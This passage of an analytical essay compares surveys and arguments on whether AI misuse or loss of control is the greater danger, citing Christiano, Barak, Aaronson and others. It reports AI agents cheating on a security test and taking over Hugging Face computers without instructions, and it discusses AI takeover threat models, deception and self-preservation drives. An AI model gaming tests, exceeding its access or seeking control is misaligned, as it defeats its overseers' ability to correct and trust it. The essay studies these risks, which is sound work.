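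Other answers in the same survey suggest that researchers took misalignment seriously without giving it priority. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. Asked what the best AI systems would be like in 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Of eleven traits, seeking power was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Someone who holds these views can regard misalignment as a real problem and still doubt that a badly set goal would lead a machine to take control.

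A team at University College London asked a more open question. In June and July 2024 it invited almost 100,000 authors of AI papers on a preprint server, and 4,260 usable responses came back. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyse the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question set no time horizon. The team read each answer and gave it up to three labels from a list of about fifty. (It had published the full questionnaire with a commentary in 2025, and the 2026 paper concentrates on risks and worries.)

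| Label | Share of answers | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
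| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

Here, "misuse" means using AI wrongly or where it does not belong. The team labeled deliberate harm "malicious use". The boundary is blurred, however, because the team's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Adding the two labels together gives about 20%, but that total includes some people who fear careless doctors or lazy students rather than deliberate harm.

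The ranking also depends on how many labels each concern is split across. The team divided fears about uncontrolled AI among several labels, including alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI (2.0%), lack of human oversight (1.9%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together they cover at most 12.3% of answers, since one answer can carry more than one label. Malicious use, manipulation (1.9%) and fraud (0.9%) together cover at most 13.4%. Grouped this way, the two concerns are almost level, and misuse has a clear lead only if misinformation counts as misuse. The share for concentrated power depends on grouping too, reaching at most 9.2% if it includes complaints about technology companies and profit-driven development.

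Some respondents compared misuse with loss of control directly. In one answer that the team labelled malicious use, the respondent worried about bad actors, armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" but was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Neither Hinton nor Bengio would dismiss rogue AI in this way, although people sometimes attribute this ordering to them.

### The chance of catastrophe by 2030

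A third survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked specialists in AI risk for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after reading one another's reasons. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. They came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

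For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. An outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no further measures aimed at AI, and once for a scenario in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Each expert also picked up to three risks as the most concerning.

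| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 21.6% or less |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 21.6% or less |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. Misalignment was not among the five most common concerns, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it.

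The specialists rated the dangers much more similarly than the University College London respondents did. Weapons and cyberattacks lead misalignment by about four points, but the misalignment estimate falls within the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and within the one for power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%). The estimates also come from different groups, because the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralization and 125 in misalignment. If specialists tend to be especially worried about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues suspect, a small difference between two risks may reflect a difference between the groups that rated them.

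The question about top concerns avoids that problem because everyone saw the whole list. On that question, weapons and cyberattacks lead misalignment by at least five points. But even the most popular choice drew only about a quarter of the panel, and with 24 risks to choose from, votes could easily be spread widely.

The panel expected mitigations to reduce every risk, cutting its estimate for misalignment by nearly half and its estimate for power centralization by somewhat less. One expert said concentrated power might be harder to reduce because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". However, the difference is small, and the experts may have had different policies in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague. They also warn that a risk with a higher starting estimate has more room to fall. The figures are therefore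 weak evidence about which risk would be easier to reduce.

The absolute numbers also call for caution. Saeri and colleagues chose respondents for their knowledge of AI risk rather than their forecasting record, and research on long-range forecasts has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Their threshold for a catastrophe also covers very unequal events, from a wave of cyberattacks that costs $100 billion to the end of humanity. A respondent who fears loss of control mainly because it could be irreversible cannot express that on this scale.

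### How the questions shape the order

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. They object that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and asks them for a probability of human extinction. In their view, such questions hide scientists' uncertainty and differences of opinion and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey.

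Grace and colleagues themselves supply some of the best evidence for this criticism. Their respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment through human inability to control AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about the same outcomes from AI advances in general gave 5%, although the general question includes inability to control AI. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question. Treating such probabilities as measurements puts too much trust in them, and Grace and colleagues say that researchers'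 predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

The criticism applies much less to the rating of eleven scenarios. Respondents did not have to make a forecast, and many of the dangers they rated have nothing to do with extinction. Their answers also broadly match the University College London results, since both groups worried a great deal about false information and misuse. Deepfakes came first, which would be unlikely in a survey designed to exaggerate fears of rogue AI.

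An open question that asks for one worry brings out whatever is most on a person's mind, and in the summer of 2024 that was likely to be something already in the news. The fact that 3% named existential risk therefore does not establish O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. A researcher may name deepfakes as the biggest worry and still think that AI has some chance of ending civilisation. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% probability to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction. This is compatible with the 3% result because people can consider an outcome possible without naming it as their biggest worry.

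The number of answers a person may give changes the results in a similar way. Someone who rates engineered viruses and badly set goals almost equally counts toward both totals in the AI Impacts survey, but would count toward only one if asked for a single worry. If most people lean slightly toward the same worry, a single-answer question can then produce a large difference between the totals.

The time horizon should also matter, and a short one should make misuse, which Hinton considers the more urgent danger, rank higher. Yet the Delphi experts, who looked only five years ahead, put misuse and misalignment close together. This is probably because almost half of them claimed expertise in misalignment, while the other two teams invited people who had published AI papers in general. Because the surveys differ in both horizon and sample, comparing their totals can't separate the two effects.

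The surveys are also hard to compare because their categories differ, above all on concentration of power. The AI Impacts scenario, which 73% found concerning, described authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. The University College London label, at 3.9%, covered dominance over AI by a few actors, and its example answer concerned corporations that control computing power, data and software. The Delphi category, at 18.0%, combined the centralisation of power with the unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert might have rated it highly because of inequality alone. No survey included a direct question about a human takeover.

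The category with the highest chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities, covers deception, weapons development, cyber offence and the ability of a system to spread copies of itself. Its definition includes harm that may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or some other failure, so it does not fit neatly under either misuse or loss of control. Saeri and colleagues placed harm that requires a person to wield AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, but they acknowledge that the two categories overlap in practice. An expert who expected a misaligned system to escape and attack its developers could reasonably have chosen either misalignment or dangerous capabilities as a top concern. The study understates the fear of loss of control if many such experts chose dangerous capabilities, and it understates the fear of misuse if experts worried about bioweapons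 did the same.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

Researchers' views of what AI is may partly explain this order of concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters.

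Field calls one cluster "AI as controllable tool". People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. The other cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the split does not simply separate concerned respondents from unconcerned ones. Respondents were more evenly divided on whether future AIs would lack goals (37% agreed) and whether people could always switch them off (35% agreed).

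The tool view leads almost directly to ranking misuse first. If an AI system has no goals of its own, it can do harm only through mistakes or through the people who use it. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group worried far more about hype. How much this argument matters also depends on whether anyone will soon build AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce it.

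Field also tested how well respondents knew the safety community's vocabulary, including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about subgoals that Hinton and Bengio both make. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

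Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

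The causation could also run the other way. People who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the terms as part of their job. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship programme that funded the study, so their answers may account for some of the link. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its label. In the survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, although few knew the term for the argument.

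Field ran a small experiment that bears on this explanation. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. They then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, a clear statement of them should have changed more minds. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

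*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) shows a similar division in podcast interviews. The researchers used several language models to extract reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, then broke each argument into premises and compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists'. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The study measures how guests argue, not how they rank the dangers, and it is not a survey.

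The pessimists mostly cited loss of control. Twelve speakers described the most prominent mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people. In another, technology outpaces human oversight. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave living things, because people design it. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as emergence versus design, which closely resembles Field's division between agents and tools.

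In the comparison by Koçak and colleagues, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements over existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and defences to keep up, and he applies this reasoning to AI-designed bioweapons and AI persuasion as well as to rogue superintelligence. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that an existential mistake allows no second attempt. If Koçak and colleagues are right, experience with more capable systems should eventually lead one side or the other to change its view.

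The prominence of loss of control on the podcast does not contradict the surveys. Koçak and colleagues looked for loss of control among arguments about existential risk, so a guest who most feared misinformation or unemployment would appear under another topic. One host also chose all the guests and most of the questions.

Neither study explains why Hinton and Bengio talk about misuse. Both men believe that advanced AI may come to seek its own survival, which puts them in the agent camp, but they also think bad actors are dangerous. Researchers who hold the tool view may give similar warnings about bioweapons and surveillance, but their reasoning starts by rejecting the premise that worries Hinton and Bengio most.

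### Who answered

Each team defined its sample by publications, professional experience or expertise. Separating newly concerned scientists from their colleagues would require asking respondents when they became concerned and whether they had spoken out, and none of these teams reports doing so. The clusters in Field's survey come closest, but they are based on respondents' beliefs about AI, not on when they formed them.

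Grace and colleagues thank Bengio by name among their participants, so his answers are in their totals, but they published only combined results, so his answers can't be separated out. They also assigned most questions at random, so he may never have seen the eleven scenarios. Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, is on the same list. Each man's answers count as much as those of any one of the thousands of researchers who have never said anything in public about catastrophe.

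The results also depend on who chose to reply. The response rate was 15% for AI Impacts, about 10% for Field and 7.6% for the University College London team. For the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to answer, and they found no sign of a large bias. Saeri and colleagues could not do this for their Delphi panel because they were looking for specialists in AI risk, and they let people nominate themselves. They accept that their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general. Three-quarters of the University College London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only nine members of the Delphi panel said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the surveys offer little evidence about the views of the people who build the most capable systems.

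A survey in February 2026 covered safety leaders, the other group in the comparison, so it does not include newly concerned scientists either. A fair test would give both groups the same forced choice, with the same time horizon and definitions. It would also need separate questions about which danger is most likely and which is worst, because Hinton has answered those two questions differently.

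The AI researchers and the Delphi panel all answered before the summer of 2026. During the Delphi study, one expert wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Eight months after the last round, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Some respondents would probably now rate loss of control higher, because news coverage of the breach gave that risk the kind of prominence that deepfakes had in 2024. But the agents also showed how much damage AI can do in a cyberattack, which could raise concern about misuse just as much.

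## Why the safety community put loss of control first, and who disagrees

The AI researchers and risk specialists who answered those surveys rated misuse at least as worrying as loss of control. The safety community, by contrast, long put more emphasis on loss of control. Its members argued that an AI takeover would be especially bad because nobody could undo it, that one more researcher would do the most good working to prevent one because few people were doing so, and that people must solve control first because nobody can put a system to good or bad use without controlling it.

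None of these reasons shows that a takeover is likely. The AI Impacts wiki sets out a separate argument for that. The argument is that developers will build or select highly competent AI systems, that competent systems will gain the power to achieve their goals, and that AIs will therefore direct the future in ways that conflict with human welfare. AI Impacts lists Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as probable supporters. It also lists the objections that AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for people, and that greater competence may not overcome every other kind of power. The reasoning also seems to apply to corporations, so its supporters must explain why corporations are not an existential threat. One possible explanation is that a corporation depends on employees who can refuse orders, whereas a large group of AI agents might not need people.

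### Whether anyone could undo a takeover

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained the title to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He defined artificial superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. If anyone builds it, he said, the most likely result is "literally everybody on the planet dying", which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

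Soares argued that developers grow AI systems rather than build them. When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can usually find the faulty line of code and correct it. Developers of modern AI run a process that adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times, until the machine can hold a conversation, and nobody quite knows why it can. If it threatens a reporter, as an early chatbot did, there is no faulty line to find. This way of making AI explains why the systems do things nobody asked for. But concluding that a much more capable system would do something lethal requires the further claim that its unintended goals would conflict with human survival.

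Christiano makes a weaker claim, and his argument that losing control would be irreversible does not depend on extinction. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots usable, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. On 9 November he gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton introduced him. In the published text, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but even if nobody did, he would regard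 a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

He gave no precise probability, saying that he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to consult and that any number would be subjective. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He hopes the true figure is much lower because he does not expect them to take the fastest path, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Gizmodo noted that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Those figures are not directly comparable with the coin flip, which assumes a reckless race.

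Christiano's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents cheated on a security test to get a good score and ended up taking over the computers running it. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions matter a great deal, because an AI without such an ambition has no reason to make its gains permanent. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he told reporters in October that such incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", but that more powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might cause irreversible ones. The breach makes his scenario easier to believe, but inferring the takeover of a government from the takeover of a test cluster is still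 an extrapolation.

Misuse and concentrated power could also cause irreversible harm. A ruler with obedient AI might hold power permanently, and an engineered pandemic could kill everyone without any AI system disobeying. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that discussion has focused on abrupt disasters and neglected smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. If she is right, several harms that each look recoverable could together become permanent. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to rank an AI takeover above fraud or an ordinary cyberattack, but not above a lasting dictatorship.

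### Whether loss of control was neglected

The argument from neglect that Hinton made in 2023 was stronger in the previous decade, when most machine learning researchers paid little attention to AI takeover.

Within the safety community, the argument from neglect could be a reason to study war or misuse rather than loss of control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes misaligned AI as one of the risks that existential risk researchers discuss most, and proposes that they also consider weaker systems, including those already in use. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) notes that the idea of a single hostile superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than other routes to catastrophe, although researchers considered the others about as likely.

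Someone who prefers to work on loss of control can argue that states already employ people to prevent war and terrorism. In a February 2026 survey, one safety leader wrote that national security agencies were likely to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term. But the same person expected the danger of an authoritarian state to come from those agencies, and wanted more work on that. So the argument holds for terrorism but not for concentration of power, because the institution that would normally provide protection may be the source of the danger.

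Loss of control may still be neglected in a narrower sense, because few outsiders can study the most capable systems. Christiano complained in his lectures that companies hold the key information. According to Infobae, he said three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data. He said they reached a conclusion similar to his about accelerating progress but could not publish the results.

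### Whether control has to come first

The word "anyone" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title reflects another argument. If nobody can steer a superintelligence, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictator builds it, because neither will get what it wants. Christiano's remark about Trump has the same implication. On this view, misuse and human takeover become serious problems only after somebody learns to control powerful AI, so control is the first problem to solve.

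The argument is sound for systems that can overpower their operators. It has little bearing on weaker ones, which people can use to do harm without controlling them well. Some kinds of misuse require less control than most beneficial uses do. A criminal who asks a model for a hundred pieces of attack software may be satisfied if ten of them work, whereas a hospital could not use a system with that failure rate.

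An obedient AI would also obey a would-be ruler, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, accepts this in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He thinks an aligned AI should follow a detailed specification reliably and reasonably, and appeal to higher values only where the specification has gaps. Humans would write the rules and decide when to change or break them. This rules out an AI equivalent of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Barak considers this tradeoff worthwhile. He acknowledges that someone could write a specification telling an AI to "do maximum harm".

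Avoiding loss of control also requires protection against theft and some agreement between rivals, both of which people concerned with misuse and concentrated power want anyway. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, there is "a good chance those systems would leak or be stolen". A thief might then run the system without the safeguards the company had been waiting for. In his second lecture, Christiano also spoke of the risk of holding back from AI while rival companies and nations use it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

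### Aaronson's Orthodox and Reform camps

In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then partway through a year at OpenAI, divided people who worried about AI into two camps. *Reform AI Alignment* responded to the common jibe that AI alignment is a religion by saying that, if so, it was large enough to have a Reform branch beside the "Orthodox" one epitomised by Yudkowsky and MIRI. Aaronson placed himself in the Reform branch and listed eight differences between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the forecast *AI 2027*, answered all eight in the comments on behalf of the Orthodox side. Five of the exchanges bear on how to rank the dangers.

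| Subject | Orthodox view, according to Aaronson | Reform view | Kokotajlo's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A misaligned AI agent deceives people while it works to destroy them | Bad people with powerful AI are at least as worrying, and become an existential risk much earlier | Aaronson describes the Orthodox view accurately, but the gap is perhaps a year |
| Other world events | They matter only if they affect a few elite engineers | War, politics and AI are all connected | Other risks are large, but small beside misaligned AI |
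| Speed | An AI goes from seeming harmless to plotting to kill everyone in hours or days | People see the disaster coming for decades but cannot agree to prevent it | Even Yudkowsky has often mentioned periods such as six months |
| Power of intelligence | A superintelligence can work out how to get any resources it needs | It would also need electricity, access to the physical world and probably human allies | It could get these fairly easily by seeming friendly, persuading people or hacking |
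| "Pivotal act" | Someone may need to use aligned AI to stop others from building misaligned AI, for instance through worldwide surveillance | Such an act could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent | The Orthodox share this fear, but expect a misaligned AI if nobody acts |

Kokotajlo guessed that for about a year humans would be able to destroy the world with AI while AIs could not yet deceive people and plan strategically on their own. He gave a 5% chance that humans would destroy it in that year, and considered the risk from misaligned AI "a lot higher". His conclusion depends heavily on how long this gap lasts. If it lasted five years and the risk stayed at 5% a year, the chance of disaster during the gap would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). His figure also leaves out misuse after the gap closes, when people could still use AI to do harm.

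Aaronson did not say how long the gap would be or give probabilities, so his view cannot be compared directly with Kokotajlo's. Events since 2022 have not settled the matter. Criminals used AI in attacks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the order Aaronson would have expected, but neither came close to the existential disasters that he and Kokotajlo were discussing.

Aaronson believed, though he had not counted, that the Reform branch already included a large fraction of safety researchers in universities and industry. The LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* included praise for how he had crystallised old divisions and a complaint that his labels would only encourage tribal conflict. A commenter on his own blog objected that the views he listed did not match the real clusters of opinion, since many people who feared misaligned superintelligence did not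 think humanity was doomed. Another scored himself on the eight points and came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Owain Evans, a safety researcher who gave the 2025 Hinton Lectures, would also be hard to place, because his slides listed misuse, with terrorism and coups as examples, beside loss of control.

### Barak's case against an inevitable takeover

In the same month, Barak and Ben Edelman published *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, and adopted Aaronson's label in its introduction. They disputed the assumption that a superior intelligence would defeat humanity, but did not argue that misuse was the greater danger. They called the risks from human use real, pointed out that Stalin, Kim Jong-un and Putin had all controlled nuclear weapons, and set the subject aside.

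Barak and Edelman distinguished AI with short-term goals from AI that plans its own long-term strategy. Others can judge an engineer's bridge design on its merits, but the value of a company head's strategy may not be clear for years. They expected AI to have its greatest advantage in short-term work because the world is chaotic, and beyond a certain horizon even a brilliant planner can predict events no better than someone using simple rules. They cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argued that the contest to consider was between a long-term AI and humans who had powerful short-term AI working for them, and they thought the humans could hold their own.

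The Swedish figures compare people with other people, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. A takeover could also depend on numbers and speed rather than brilliant strategy. Christiano expects billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans and think much faster. Barak and Edelman also relied on the state of the technology in 2022, when reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Companies have since used it to train agents for practical work. In November 2026 Christiano said that AI systems could acceptably do about 40% of the freelance jobs in a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, up from less than 2% a year earlier. Those jobs are about ten hours long, far short of a strategy carried out over years, but AI has moved quickly away from the purely short-term tools on which Barak and Edelman rested their hopes.

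By January 2025 Barak expected AI to reach the level of AGI in two to four years, and to become superhuman in more and more areas over a similar period. He still argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. His first example was Kim Jong-un, whom he called one of the most misaligned people who ever lived, and whose country has more than 50 nuclear bombs. North Korea does show that a hostile power can exist without destroying everyone else. But other states are much stronger than North Korea, and the analogy would fail if the misaligned AI were the stronger side. Barak wanted developers to spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and other protections. He and Christiano differ most on whether that would keep the balance in humanity's favour.

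Barak also thought it more important to detect dangerous behaviour than to prevent it, and he illustrated this mostly with human wrongdoers. He argued that a person who wants to build a biological weapon will not give up because a chatbot refuses to help, so someone must find and stop that person. A LessWrong commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* broadly agreed with his claims but found this example strange. The commenter considered misuse through a company's online service "a tiny fraction of risk from powerful AI", and valued detection because catching an AI scheming might persuade organisations to change course. The two supported the same safeguard but disagreed about which danger it was for.

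### How safety researchers spread their bets in 2020

The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett shows how far opinion already varied inside the community. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The organisations they approached included MIRI and also Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, which could include a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. They then divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

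- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs:** developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people eventually die out or lose all say over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
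- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** one or more people or groups intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The concerns about influence-seeking AIs and easy-to-measure goals come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. So even people who worried mainly about misalignment were no longer thinking only of a single hostile machine.

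The median probability for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%. War and misuse each averaged at least 15%, or at least 30% together. Loss of control still had the largest share, but respondents also gave substantial probability to other scenarios.

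The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. Clarke and colleagues caution that some may have done so only because they came to expect another catastrophe first.

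The survey's design probably favoured loss of control. Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI, so an unsure respondent who spread the probability evenly would have given misaligned AI more than war and misuse combined. The existential threshold also excluded attacks that kill millions but leave civilisation able to recover. The survey had no separate scenario for a human takeover, so respondents who feared a permanent dictatorship had to put it under misuse or "other". This makes the survey a poor measure of concern about concentrated power.

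### What safety leaders wanted in February 2026

By February 2026, human takeover had its own category in a survey of leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, held before the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more effort on human takeover. The mean score was +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover.

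The question was about the next unit of effort, so these scores do not mean that the leaders considered human takeover more likely or worse. Someone who thought the community spent 70% of its resources on misaligned AI and 5% on human takeover, but would have preferred 65% and 10%, should have answered "less" for misaligned AI and "more" for human takeover, while still giving misaligned AI more than six times as much. Some respondents said in their comments that they had answered according to how neglected each problem was, which had once been a reason to work on loss of control and was now a reason for some people to favour other work.

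Respondents who thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for preventing a misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The slightly negative average came almost entirely from the second group. The organisers did not establish why the groups differed. People who expect AGI soon may feel that alignment research has little time left, while those with longer timelines may trust existing efforts to continue and look for gaps.

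Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. These choices were still consistent with concern about loss of control, because laws and international agreements could also slow the development of uncontrollable systems.

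Readers raised two objections to the published results. One commenter said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he estimated made up perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had then recommended memos in which central figures from that cluster urged more work on human takeover, and had polled the same people. He also found the question confusing. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for human takeover must mean less for something else. The +0.78 could therefore partly explain the −0.14.

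One of the organisers agreed that the group was selective, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter supposed. The organisers highlighted certain memos only at first, and then ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in the voting. The organiser also thought it likely that many people had completed the survey before reading any memos, but did not have full data to confirm this. The objection about selection still applies to the votes, because the voters were the same invited group. The survey is good evidence that an influential part of the safety community wanted more work on human takeover, but weak evidence of what the rest of the community wanted.

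The survey predates the Hugging Face breach by five months. Christiano now sees a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Anyone at the summit who has since come to share his view would now belong with the respondents who expected AGI soon, and that group leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

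## How planning for misuse changes the technical problem

Researchers who worry mainly about loss of control usually imagine a well-meaning developer and ask whether its system will do what the developer intends. Planning for misuse means also accounting for people who mean harm. Some will be that developer's customers, some may run the company or government that owns the system, and others may build their own systems, and each case poses a different problem for engineers. Capable AI may also help, since defenders can use it against attackers.

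### Safeguards against hostile users

Grey and Segerie observe that in misuse, an AI system may work exactly as its designers planned. A developer who fears misuse therefore needs a system that refuses some of its users. This standard is stricter than ordinary reliability. A chatbot that handled 99.9% of requests correctly would be an excellent product, but hostile users can keep rewording a request until they find a version it mishandles.

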